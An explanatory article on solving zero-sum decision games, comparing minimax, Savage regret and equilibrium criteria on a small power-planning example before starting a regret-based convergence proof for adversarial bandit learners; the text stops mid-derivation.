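# Solving Zero-Sum Decision Games with Adversarial Bandit Algorithms

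## The decision problem written as a zero-sum game

A zero-sum decision game represents a choice whose result depends on circumstances that nobody can assign probabilities to. The decision maker picks one of several options, an imaginary opponent picks the circumstances, and whatever the decision maker gains the opponent loses. In game theory, the solution is the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff whatever circumstances the opponent picks. When there are very many options and circumstances, adversarial bandit algorithms can find that strategy approximately. These algorithms learn by repeatedly choosing among the same actions and observing only the payoff of the chosen action, in settings where an opponent may control the payoffs.

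Electricity planning is a typical case. Investors in power plants and transmission lines have to guess future fuel prices, progress in solar panels and future carbon laws. *Scenario-based decision-making for power systems investment planning* (Liu and Teytaud, 2016) places such uncertainties "somewhere between stochastic and adversarial" because the data for estimating probabilities do not exist and some of the outcomes depend on governments with interests of their own. Its formulation needs only two finite lists and a table of numbers.

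### Policies, scenarios and rewards

The decision maker has $K$ policies to choose from, and there are $S$ possible scenarios for the unknown circumstances. The reward $R(k,s)$ is the payoff of policy $k$ if scenario $s$ occurs. These values form the reward matrix, which has one row for each policy and one column for each scenario. The opponent who chooses the column is called Nature, although the scenarios cover wars, laws and inventions as well as the climate.

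Planners can usually model ordinary randomness, such as the wind in a given year, with probabilities, so it does not need an opponent. Liu and Teytaud include it in the reward as a random disturbance, which makes $R(k,s)$ an average. A query is one run of the simulator for one policy and one scenario, and it gives a noisy sample of $R(k,s)$.

The theory is simplest when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the range puts rewards in any unit on this scale. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every entry of the matrix leaves the best strategies unchanged and only shifts the amount they guarantee. Multiplying every entry by a positive constant also leaves the best strategies unchanged. After rescaling, a loss of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes.

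A matrix with three policies and two scenarios is enough to show every idea that follows:

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Policy A suits scenario 1, policy B suits scenario 2, and policy C pays the same modest amount either way.

### Mixed strategies and the value of the game

A pure strategy commits to a single policy and guarantees the lowest number in that policy's row, which is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, and 0.4 for C. A cautious planner restricted to pure strategies would choose C, as Wald's criterion, an older rule for such decisions, recommends.

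A mixed strategy is a probability distribution $p$ over the policies; the decision maker draws one policy from it. Nature can mix too, with a distribution $q$ over the scenarios. The expected reward when both mix is

$$R(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_k\,R(k,s)\,q_s ,$$

and $R(p,s)$ or $R(k,q)$ denotes the same quantity when one side plays a pure strategy. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$ in scenario 1 and $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.5$ in scenario 2. The coin toss therefore guarantees 0.5, more than any single policy can. The guarantee concerns the expected reward only. Once the coin has fallen, the decision maker holds A or B and may still end up with 0.2 or 0.1.

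The value of the game is the largest expected reward that any mixed strategy can guarantee:

$$V=\max_{p}\,\min_{s}\,R(p,s).$$

We only need to take the minimum over single scenarios, because a mixture of scenarios gives an average of the values $R(p,s)$, which cannot be less than the smallest of them.

Nature faces the mirror-image problem of holding the decision maker's reward down. With a pure strategy Nature does badly: scenario 1 lets the decision maker collect 0.9 and scenario 2 lets the decision maker collect 0.8. So with pure strategies the decision maker can secure 0.4, Nature can enforce a ceiling of 0.8, and the space between stays undecided. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, note that without randomness such a space usually remains. Mixing closes it completely. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"),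 proved that for every finite matrix

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{s}\,R(p,s)\;=\;V\;=\;\min_{q}\,\max_{k}\,R(k,q).$$

This is the minimax theorem. Half of it is easy, since for any $p$ and $q$ the guarantee $\min_s R(p,s)$ is at most $R(p,q)$, which is at most the ceiling $\max_k R(k,q)$. The surprising half is that the largest guarantee equals the smallest ceiling. So neither side loses anything by announcing its optimal probabilities in advance, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

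A pair $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium if neither side can improve its expected result by changing its own strategy alone. Karlin and Peres prove that in a zero-sum game the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which $p$ attains the best guarantee and $q$ the best ceiling. They also give a test for solving small games by hand. Against $q$, every policy that $p$ uses must earn the same amount, and every other policy must earn no more.

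Let $q$ be the probability of scenario 1 in the example. Policy A then earns $0.2+0.7q$, policy B earns $0.8-0.7q$, and policy C earns 0.4 whatever $q$ is. A and B earn the same when $1.4q=0.6$, so $q=3/7$, and both then earn 0.5. C earns less, so the equilibrium never plays it. Playing A with probability $a$ and B with probability $1-a$ gives an expected reward of $0.1+0.8a$ in scenario 1 and $0.8-0.6a$ in scenario 2, and these are equal at $a=1/2$. The equilibrium therefore plays A and B with probability 1/2 each and gives scenario 1 probability 3/7, and the value of the game is 0.5.

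A drawing gives the same answer, using the method in *MA3662 Lecture 8*, from City, University of London, for games in which one player has only two strategies. The method plots each policy's earnings as a straight line over $q$, and Nature chooses the $q$ where the upper edge of the figure is lowest. The rising line of A and the falling line of B cross at that point, at $q=3/7$ and height 0.5, and the flat line of C lies below the upper edge everywhere. C never matters because the coin toss between A and B earns 0.5 in both scenarios, which is more than C earns in either, although neither A nor B alone beats C in both.

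### Solving a small game exactly

Larger games need a systematic method. Finding the best guarantee is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, states it in a few lines, which in the present notation read:

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k}p_k R(k,s)\ge v\ \text{ for every } s,\qquad \sum_k p_k=1,\qquad p_k\ge 0 .$$

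The number $v$ is the guarantee, and each scenario contributes one inequality to enforce it. With probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three policies, the inequalities of the example are

$$0.9a+0.1b+0.4c\ge v,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b+0.4c\ge v .$$

The choice $a=b=1/2$, $c=0$ satisfies both inequalities with $v=0.5$. No choice does better, because adding 3/7 of the left inequality to 4/7 of the right one gives $0.5a+0.5b+0.4c\ge v$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the left side is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when $c=0$.

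The multipliers 3/7 and 4/7 are Nature's equilibrium strategy because Nature's problem, finding the lowest ceiling, is the dual of the decision maker's linear program. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from the general result that a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. The link between game theory and linear programming goes back to October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality.

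### Measuring how far a strategy falls short

An approximate method will return strategies that miss the equilibrium by some margin, so the margin needs a definition. The exploitability of a mixed strategy is the distance between the value of the game and what the strategy guarantees:

$$\text{expl}(p)=V-\min_s R(p,s).$$

The exploitability of A alone is $0.5-0.2=0.3$, that of B alone is 0.4, and that of C alone is $0.5-0.4=0.1$. C is the least exploitable single policy, but the equilibrium never plays it. The equilibrium plays A half the time, although A alone is three times as exploitable as C, because A is valuable as part of a mixture.

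Nature's strategies have an exploitability too, $\text{expl}(q)=\max_k R(k,q)-V$. The sum of the two is the duality gap, in which $V$ cancels:

$$\text{gap}(p,q)=\max_k R(k,q)-\min_s R(p,s).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. Anyone who has the matrix can compute it without solving the game. Its two terms are also lower and upper bounds on the unknown value. If the decision maker plays each of the three policies with probability 1/3, the guarantee is $1.4/3\approx0.467$. If Nature plays each scenario with probability 1/2, the best reply is A, which earns 0.55. The value therefore lies between 0.467 and 0.55. The gap is about 0.083, of which 0.033 is the decision maker's exploitability and 0.05 is Nature's.

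A pair is an epsilon-equilibrium if neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating:

$$\max_k R(k,q)-R(p,q)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(p,q)-\min_s R(p,s)\le\varepsilon .$$

The two left-hand sides again add up to the gap, which Zhang (2026) defines in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* as the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. A gap of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore implies an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Conversely, an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium ensures only that the gap, and hence each player's exploitability, is at most $2\varepsilon$.

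A mixture with small exploitability can still include bad policies. Playing A and B with probability 0.45 each and C with probability 0.10 guarantees 0.49, so the exploitability is only 0.01, but one draw in ten is C, which has probability zero in the equilibrium. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, doubt that a rational player would put even a little weight on a very bad option. They also study a stricter notion, the well-supported equilibrium, which puts weight only on options whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply's.

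### When nobody can fill in the matrix

All of this assumes a complete matrix, which quickly becomes unrealistic as problems grow. In Liu and Teytaud's test problem, a policy sets each of ten investments, including coal, wind power and storage in Scandinavia, to one of three levels. A scenario does the same for nine uncertain developments, such as a breakthrough in nuclear fusion. That makes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ policies, $3^9=19{,}683$ scenarios and about 1.16 billion entries. Storing them would take only about nine gigabytes, but computing them could take far too long. The reward in the test problem is a short formula, but Liu and Teytaud point out that in a real planning problem each entry could take hours to compute. At one hour per entry, a single machine would need some 130,000 years.

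Noise increases the number of runs needed. Researchers in other fields who analyse games through simulators usually handle it by running the simulator several times for each combination and averaging the results, as the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that if the estimates are accurate for all combinations at once, the equilibria of the estimated game are close to those of the true one. This approach is sound for games of moderate size, but it needs at least one run for every combination.

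Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, show that a method that must find an exact equilibrium of every zero-sum game with $k$ rows and $k$ columns has to query all $k^2$ entries, however it chooses its queries. Fearnley and Savani prove that a deterministic method, which picks its queries by a fixed rule, still needs a number of queries proportional to $k^2$ to find an approximate equilibrium, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. In terms of policies and scenarios, their argument is that the matrix may contain a scenario in which every policy earns zero. An adversary who knows the rule can answer the queries so that any column with few queried entries could still be that scenario, and Nature's strategy is far from optimal if it gives that column too little weight.

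Random queries defeat this adversary, who can no longer prepare the answers. Fearnley and Savani cite a randomised method by Goldberg and Roth that finds an epsilon-equilibrium of a zero-sum game with on the order of $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ queries. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as $k$ grows, this is a vanishing share of the matrix. At a precision of $1/(6k)$, however, Fearnley and Savani show that randomised methods also need on the order of $k^2$ queries. A planner with tens of thousands of policies and scenarios therefore has to settle for an approximate equilibrium and estimate it from randomly drawn entries, one noisy simulation at a time.

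## What it means to treat an unknown scenario as an opponent

The equilibrium is one of several rules for choosing without probabilities, and they give different answers even for a table of six numbers. Milnor (1951) studied such rules axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*, listing properties that a sensible rule should have and working out which rules have them. Four rules matter for the planner, and each gives a definite answer for policies A, B and C.

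### Four criteria on one table

Wald's maximin criterion, after the statistician Abraham Wald, judges every policy by its worst scenario and takes the best of these worst cases:

$$\max_k\,\min_s\,R(k,s).$$

In the example it picks C, with a guarantee of 0.4.

Savage's criterion, after the statistician Leonard Savage, measures mistakes instead of rewards. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the difference between the best reward available in that scenario and the reward of the policy:

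$$\text{regret}(k,s)=\max_{k'}R(k',s)-R(k,s).$$

The decision maker then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best rewards are 0.9 in scenario 1 and 0.8 in scenario 2, so policy A has regrets of 0 and 0.6, policy B has 0.8 and 0, and policy C has 0.5 and 0.4. The largest regrets are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so the decision maker again chooses C. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the word "loss" because "regret" suggests that the decision maker will eventually learn how much the mistake reduced the reward. Learning theory instead uses "regret" for the total shortfall over many rounds of play. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend Savage's criterion for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact.

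Treating all scenarios as equally probable gives a third answer, A, which has the highest average reward at 0.55, compared with 0.45 for B and 0.4 for C. The equilibrium criterion, $\max_p\min_s R(p,s)$, gives the coin toss between A and B, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Wald and Savage, because only the equilibrium player may randomise. Liu and Teytaud set it up the same way. But Savage includes mixtures in his rule from the start. His example is a library customer who cannot decide between two dreadful detective stories and can always flip a coin to eliminate one. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald also allows randomised decisions, and notes that his 1939 outline, the version Liu and Teytaud cite, covered only non-randomised ones. The equilibrium criterion is Wald's later rule, stated for rewards.

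Applying Savage's rule with mixtures means solving a zero-sum game on the table of regrets. If the decision maker plays A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the expected regret is $0.8(1-a)$ in scenario 1 and $0.6a$ in scenario 2. The two are equal at $a=4/7$, where both are $0.48/1.4\approx0.343$. Including C cannot lower this worst-case regret, because when scenario 1 has probability 3/7, A and B both have an average regret of 0.343 and C has 0.443.

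| Criterion | Choice | Lowest expected reward | Largest expected regret | Average of the two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, single policies | C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Savage, single policies | C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Equal probabilities | A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Equilibrium | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Savage, mixtures | A 4/7, B 3/7 | 0.457 | 0.343 | 0.507 |

When mixtures are allowed, no criterion gives C any weight. The equilibrium and Savage's mixture differ by only one fourteenth in the weight they give A, but the equilibrium has the better guarantee and Savage's mixture has the smaller maximum regret.

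### Whether Nature can see the decision

Liu and Teytaud assume that nobody can assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they defend the equilibrium by comparing what each criterion assumes about timing. In Wald's formula for single policies, the minimum over scenarios comes after the maximum over policies. They interpret this to mean that Nature learns the decision and then picks the most harmful scenario. They argue that this is hard to believe, since the technological limit of solar panels will not get worse because a country invests heavily in solar power. Savage's formula has the same order, so Nature could still slow the progress of wind turbines because planners had chosen wind. At an equilibrium, both sides decide privately, and they conclude that this makes it the more intuitive criterion.

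The order of the maximum and minimum is not enough to support this argument, because the equilibrium formula also has its minimum after its maximum. Read literally, that formula describes a game in which the decision maker announces the probabilities $p$ and Nature then responds. By von Neumann's theorem, the decision maker's optimal expected payoff is the same as if Nature had to announce its probabilities first.

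What does matter is whether Nature sees how the coin lands. If it does, it can choose the worst scenario for the policy actually drawn, and a mixture $p$ earns only

$$\sum_k p_k\,\min_s R(k,s)\;\le\;\max_k\,\min_s R(k,s).$$

The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The coin toss is then worth $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, and the decision maker does best by choosing C, which is worth 0.4. Wald's criterion for single policies is therefore right when the opponent observes the chosen policy, and the equilibrium is right when the opponent knows at most the probabilities.

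The planner has to check that the scenario does not depend on the result of the draw. This is a safe assumption for the physics of nuclear fusion, but not for governments and suppliers, because power plants are hard to hide. Liu and Teytaud give the example of India's uranium imports from Russia, which declined to supply more in 2004 and did not resume deliveries until the end of 2008. A supplier in that position knows which reactors the customer has built. A planner can handle this by splitting the scenario into a part $t$ that cannot react and a part $u$ that can. The planner then replaces each reward with $\min_u R(k,t,u)$ and solves the game over $k$ and $t$ alone. The new rewards account for the reactive opponent's best reply, and randomising still helps against $t$.

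Even where the premise holds, it shows less than Liu and Teytaud suggest. It rules out a Nature that reacts, but it doesn't show that Nature has chosen to do harm. C guarantees 0.4 whether or not Nature reacts, so an unreactive Nature doesn't weaken the case for C's guarantee and only makes the coin toss's higher guarantee available. It remains unclear why a planner should want a guarantee at all, and whether a guarantee about the average over one's own coin toss is worth having.

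### An opponent without a motive

The weak point of the analogy, as Wald saw, is that the experimenter wants to minimise risk but we can hardly say that Nature wants to maximise it. He argues that because Nature's choice is unknown, it may be reasonable to "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". The mathematics supports him to the extent that the equilibrium mixture satisfies $R(p,s)\ge V$ for every scenario $s$, whether it is hostile, indifferent or friendly.

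A decision maker who prepares for the worst, however, gives up rewards in other scenarios. Savage takes an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in which this sacrifice is out of proportion to the protection gained. Someone estimates the unknown frequency of an event from 100,000 trials and wants the squared error to be small. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the observed frequency pulled slightly towards one half. If the true frequency is exactly one half, the observed frequency itself has an error only 0.64% larger. Once the true frequency is 0.04 or more away from one half, the observed frequency is the better estimate, and its advantage grows with the distance. Most people would accept the slightly larger worst-case error, and Savage concludes that the minimax rule is at best a rule of thumb.

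Savage also says the rule is acceptable when the largest possible loss is small compared with the losses that other serious options could bring in scenarios that are at least somewhat credible. A decision maker can then answer a confident tip by pointing out how little can be lost. Savage thinks this happens often in statistics, because cheap observations shrink the largest loss. A planner who must commit to power plants before knowing the scenario usually has no such observations. In the small example, the smallest achievable regret is 0.343, more than half of the 0.6 that A alone risks, so the condition is hardly met.

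Savage defends only the rule based on regret. He calls the rule based on rewards "utterly untenable for statistics", and gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Using the old ladder costs 10 units if it is defective and earns 1 if it is sound, while buying a new one costs 1 in either case. A decision maker who maximises the worst-case reward buys a new ladder, however many tests indicate that the old one is sound, because no option does better than $-1$ in the defective scenario. Mixing does not help, since any chance of using the old ladder lowers the reward in that scenario, so the objection also applies to the equilibrium of the reward matrix. The regret rule avoids this objection by comparing each reward with the best reward in the same scenario.

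Regret has its own defect, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. In the example, adding a policy D that earns 1 in scenario 1 and nothing in scenario 2 raises the best reward in scenario 1 to 1. The weight on A in Savage's mixture then rises from 4/7 to 9/14, although D itself gets no weight. Savage compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. The equilibrium of the rewards does not change, because D earns only 3/7 against Nature's mixture. Computing that equilibrium also takes fewer queries, because a single regret requires the best reward in its column, which may take as many queries as there are policies.

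### The least favourable prior

Nature's mixture can be interpreted without an opponent, as a prior, which is a probability distribution that someone holds over the scenarios before seeing evidence. A decision maker with prior $q$ would choose the policy with the highest $R(k,q)$ and expect to earn $\max_k R(k,q)$. In the example, this maximum is 0.83 if scenario 1 has probability 0.9, 0.55 if it has probability 0.5, and 0.5 if it has probability 3/7. No prior gives less than 0.5. Wald called Nature's equilibrium strategy the least favourable a priori distribution because the best response earns least under that belief.

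On this reading, the equilibrium and the equal-probability criterion both start from a prior but use different ones. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) explain that such a distribution can represent either the decision maker's own belief or a random process that Nature really runs. They use the worst-case version to choose plans for problems that unfold over time. They note that when the game has a value, some policy does equally well in all cases and is also the best response to some belief. The coin toss between A and B is such a policy.

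A decision maker who really believed in the least favourable prior would have no reason to toss the coin, since A, B and every mixture of them earn 0.5 against it. As Savage points out, the expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rewards of its parts, so someone with definite probabilities never strictly prefers the mixture to its best part. But A alone guarantees only 0.2. The prior identifies which policies are worth mixing, but the proportions come from requiring a guarantee.

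The least favourable prior depends only on the rewards, so it is not a forecast either. If B's reward in scenario 2 rises from 0.8 to 1, nature's equilibrium probability for scenario 1 rises from 3/7 to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about how likely the scenarios are. The most heavily weighted scenarios are the ones that constrain the choice, and planners who present them as the likely ones would be misreading the prior.

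### A decision made only once

A country builds its power system only once, so it can't average good and bad results over many coin tosses. The coin toss can give it a reward of only 0.1, while C always gives at least 0.4. Liu and Teytaud concede that a random output might be a drawback for users.

Whether expected reward is a sensible target depends partly on the units. It is sensible if rewards are utilities, numbers scaled so that the decision maker cares only about their expectation, because utilities already account for any dislike of gambling. Monetary rewards must first be converted to utilities, and the best strategy depends on the conversion. If utility is the square root of the reward, which represents a mild dislike of risk, the best mixture plays A with probability 0.54 and is worth as much as a certain reward of 0.43, more than C's 0.4. If utility is the logarithm of the reward,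 which penalizes very low rewards more heavily, the best mixture of A and B is worth only as much as a certain reward of 0.36, and the equilibrium plays C every time. Savage doubts that people can write down their utilities very accurately, so the planner should try more than one scale.

Even when the table's entries are utilities, people disagree about whether tossing a coin can remove uncertainty about the world. The dispute goes back to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which described deliberate choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In its best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people are indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio. Howard Raiffa replied the same year that a coin toss removes the difference between the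 urns. Someone who bets on red in the unknown urn after heads and on black after tails has a one-half chance of winning, whichever colour is drawn. The coin toss between A and B has the same structure, with the scenario in place of the ball.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems in Raiffa's argument. First, Raiffa takes each colour of ball in turn and finds that the coin gives a known chance of winning. One can equally well take each side of the coin in turn, and after heads the bettor holds a bet on red in an urn of unknown composition. The argument also assumes, second, that the bettor may choose the colour and, third, that the bettor will abide by the coin.

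Saito turns the disagreement over the coin into a number. In his model a person gives weight $\delta$ to the view that randomising removes the uncertainty and weight $1-\delta$ to the view that it does not. For someone who judges every option by its worst scenario, the value of a mixture is

$$\delta\,\min_s R(p,s)+(1-\delta)\sum_k p_k\,\min_s R(k,s).$$

The left-hand term is the value when Nature cannot see the draw, and the right-hand term is the value when it can. The coin toss between A and B is worth $0.5\delta+0.15(1-\delta)$, which exceeds C's 0.4 only if $\delta$ is above 5/7. Someone who sets $\delta$ below 5/7 should build C, and this is not a mathematical error.

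Later work ties the weight to timing. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that the standard framework puts the ambiguous event before the coin toss, and argue that this order is sometimes too restrictive. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which the decision maker believes that Nature has settled part of the uncertainty before the decision and will settle the rest afterwards, so randomising may remove only some of the ambiguity. A power planner faces both kinds of uncertainty, because whether a cheap fusion reactor is physically possible is already settled, but the carbon laws of twenty years from now are not.

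Abiding by the coin is harder in the planning example than with the urns. If the coin selects A, the planner holds a policy that could yield 0.2 while C, with its 0.4, is still available. A planner cautious enough to want a guarantee before the toss therefore has reason to abandon the result. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes a person in Raiffa's example who wants to toss the coin again after every toss and may end up with the safe bet after all.

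They also tested the hedge on people. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown ratio. Some groups could also let a third party choose between green and yellow by tossing a coin after the balls had been drawn. With no further explanation, 26% chose the coin and 37% bet on white, although the coin gives a 50% chance of winning and white only 49%. A short video explaining Raiffa's reasoning raised the share choosing the coin to 67%. After a video describing the situation after the coin lands on each side, 41% chose the coin and 41% chose white. After both videos, 55% chose the coin and 23% chose white.

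Other groups had no coin on the list, and a video told them that they could imagine one. After both explanations, 58% of them bet on white, compared with 23% where the experimenter ran the toss and enforced the result. Kuzmics and colleagues decided on this comparison after seeing the data, but the difference is large. The groups had only 44 to 60 members and a single percentage point was at stake, so the results are weak evidence about decisions worth billions. Still, the experiment suggests that people accept a mixture more readily when someone else carries it out and holds them to it, which is useful in practice.

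Experimental evidence suggests that people differ in how they treat such a draw. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay out on one chosen at random, and that random choice can serve as a hedge. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon and colleagues (2022) estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants combined their answers into one problem, as someone using the hedge would, while the other half took each question in isolation.

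A planner may be able to split the budget between A and B instead of tossing a coin to choose one. If half of A and half of B together earn half of each reward, the plan is certain to yield 0.5 in both scenarios. Saito's formalism distinguishes this averaging within each scenario from a random choice between options, and a person who sees no benefit in the random choice can still value the average. But the split matches the coin toss's average reward only if rewards are linear in the amounts invested, and in power systems they are not. One term in Liu and Teytaud's test formula multiplies storage by wind power, so half of each gives a quarter of the joint benefit, while an even chance of full investment in both or in neither gives half on average. Another term contains the square root of the investment in long-distance transmission lines, so half the investment gives about 71% of the effect.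 A feasible split should therefore be listed in the table as a separate policy, with its own simulated rewards.

### Which scenarios are on the list

All these criteria depend on a list of scenarios that someone has to write. The equal-probability rule is the most obviously sensitive to how the list is written. If scenario 2 is listed twice, say under two names for the same development, B's average rises to 0.567 and A's falls to 0.433, so the recommendation switches from A to B because of wording alone. The duplicate column doesn't affect the other three criteria, because they depend on the worst entry and not on the number of columns.

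The value of the game and the equilibrium weights are sensitive to how the planner defines the scenarios, though. Suppose that A's reward of 0.2 in scenario 2 is an average over two developments, one in which A earns 0.4 and one in which it earns nothing, while B and C earn the same in both. Listing the two developments as separate scenarios lowers the value of the game from 0.5 to 0.45 and the equilibrium weight on A from 1/2 to 7/16. Planners therefore have to decide which uncertainties to treat as scenarios and which to treat as ordinary randomness to average over.

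As in the ladder example, a single scenario in which every policy does badly can determine the equilibrium. If we add to the original table a scenario 3 in which A and B earn nothing and C earns 0.1, the equilibrium becomes C with certainty, and the value of the game falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This happens however improbable scenario 3 is, and even though C is only slightly better in it. Savage's mixture does not change, because its regret in scenario 3 is only 0.1.

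Large, automatically generated lists of scenarios are likely to contain such columns. The 19,683 scenarios in Liu and Teytaud's test problem include every combination of extremes, such as a climate disaster together with nuclear terrorism and no technical breakthrough. They contrast their method with the usual practice, in which experts choose a few realistic scenarios, find the best policy for each and compare the results by hand. Experts may miss an important scenario, but they would leave out absurd combinations. Liu and Teytaud also propose handling two objectives by listing each scenario twice, with one copy scored on cost and the other on greenhouse gases. The scaling of the scores sets an exchange rate between money and emissions, and this rate can decide the outcome because the worst copy determines the guarantee.

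Savage describes a paper napkin manufacturer deciding how much to spend on quality control. The manufacturer is uncertain about both the quality of the napkins and the public's reaction to poor quality. Savage says that applying the minimax rule rigorously to both uncertainties would take the manufacturer out of the napkin business. He suggests using the rule for napkin quality, which the manufacturer can inspect, and personal probabilities for the public's reaction. Planners do something similar when they average over the weather and treat only the remaining uncertainties as Nature's moves.

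Whoever writes the list of scenarios also gains power over the decision. Savage considers a group whose members disagree about the probabilities, and treats each opinion as a scenario, so that the group minimises the largest loss that any member expects. He calls this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred, and he warns that members could misstate their opinions to steer the result. Liu and Teytaud mention that negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference brought a huge number of scenarios. If the decision depends on the worst scenario, any delegation allowed to add one can change the result.

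Savage's solution is to exclude opinions that almost everyone in the field regards as absurd, which brings a judgement of probability back in. Planners can make that judgement openly by limiting the distributions that Nature may choose. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis do this by taking the worst case over a restricted set of priors, for example those consistent with an observed statistic. Suppose the planners in the example agree only that scenario 1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Policy A then earns at least 0.55 on average, and no mixture can guarantee more, so the planners no longer need the coin toss.

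## Why two low-regret learners produce an approximate equilibrium

A planner who can only sample the reward matrix can approximate an equilibrium by having two learning algorithms play against each other. In each round, one algorithm picks a policy, the other picks a scenario, and both learn from the reward returned by a single simulator run. Each algorithm only needs low regret, meaning that it does about as well as it would have done by repeating its best single action. If both achieve this, the frequencies with which they played their actions form an approximate equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it requires a stronger regret bound than many bandit algorithms have.

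### Regret, pseudo-regret and Nash regret

Let $k_t$ and $s_t$ be the policy and the scenario played in round $t$, out of $T$ rounds. The decision maker's regret is the difference between what the best single policy would have collected against the same scenarios and what the decision maker did collect:

$$D_T=\max_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(k,s_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(k_t,s_t).$$

Nature wants rewards to be low, so its regret is

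$$N_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(k_t,s_t)-\min_s\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(k_t,s).$$

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this quantity weak regret because they also compare learners with sequences that switch between actions. Savage's regret uses the best policy for each scenario as its benchmark, whereas weak regret uses a single policy for all rounds.

Both algorithms choose at random, so $D_T$ differs from run to run, and its average over runs is the expected regret. Pseudo-regret takes the average before picking the best policy:

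$$\max_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(k,s_t)-R(k_t,s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the policy that is best on average rather than the one that was best in each run, so it is never larger than expected regret, as Audibert and Bubeck (2010) note in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*. Nash regret, $TV-\mathbb{E}\sum_t R(k_t,s_t)$, compares the learner with the value of the game instead of a fixed policy. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) judge learners by this measure in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*.

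Pseudo-regret, expected regret and Nash regret already differ after two rounds of the three-policy example. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin between the scenarios in each round and the decision maker plays A twice. A has the highest average reward against the coin, 0.55, so the pseudo-regret is 0. With probability 1/4, scenario 2 comes up twice, and A collects 0.4 where B would have collected 1.6, a regret of 1.2. In every other case A was the best choice in hindsight, so the expected regret is 0.3. The value of the game is 0.5 per round and A earns 1.1 on average over the two rounds, so the Nash regret is $-0.1$. As *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out, Nash regret can be negative because the opponent may play badly.

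Nash regret never exceeds pseudo-regret, because the best fixed policy earns at least as much as the equilibrium mixture would have, and that mixture earns at least $V$ per round on average. Auer and colleagues use this to show that a learner who knows only the number of rows and the range of the rewards can earn nearly the value of an unknown game. The shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and does not depend on the number of columns. A bound on pseudo-regret is enough for this purpose, but a planner wants the run to produce a strategy to recommend.

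### The proof

Let $\hat p_k$ be the fraction of the $T$ rounds in which the decision maker played policy $k$, and $\hat q_s$ the fraction in which Nature played scenario $s$. These frequencies are the two average strategies. Averaging the rewards of a fixed policy over the rounds is the same as playing it against $\hat q$, and likewise for a fixed scenario:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}R(k,s_t)=R(k,\hat q),\qquad \frac1T\sum_t R(k_t,s)=R(\hat p,s).$$

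Write $\bar r$ for the average reward actually paid. Dividing the two regrets by $T$ gives

$$\frac{D_T}{T}=\max_k R(k,\hat q)-\bar r,\qquad \frac{N_T}{T}=\bar r-\min_s R(\hat p,s).$$

When we add them, $\bar r$ cancels:

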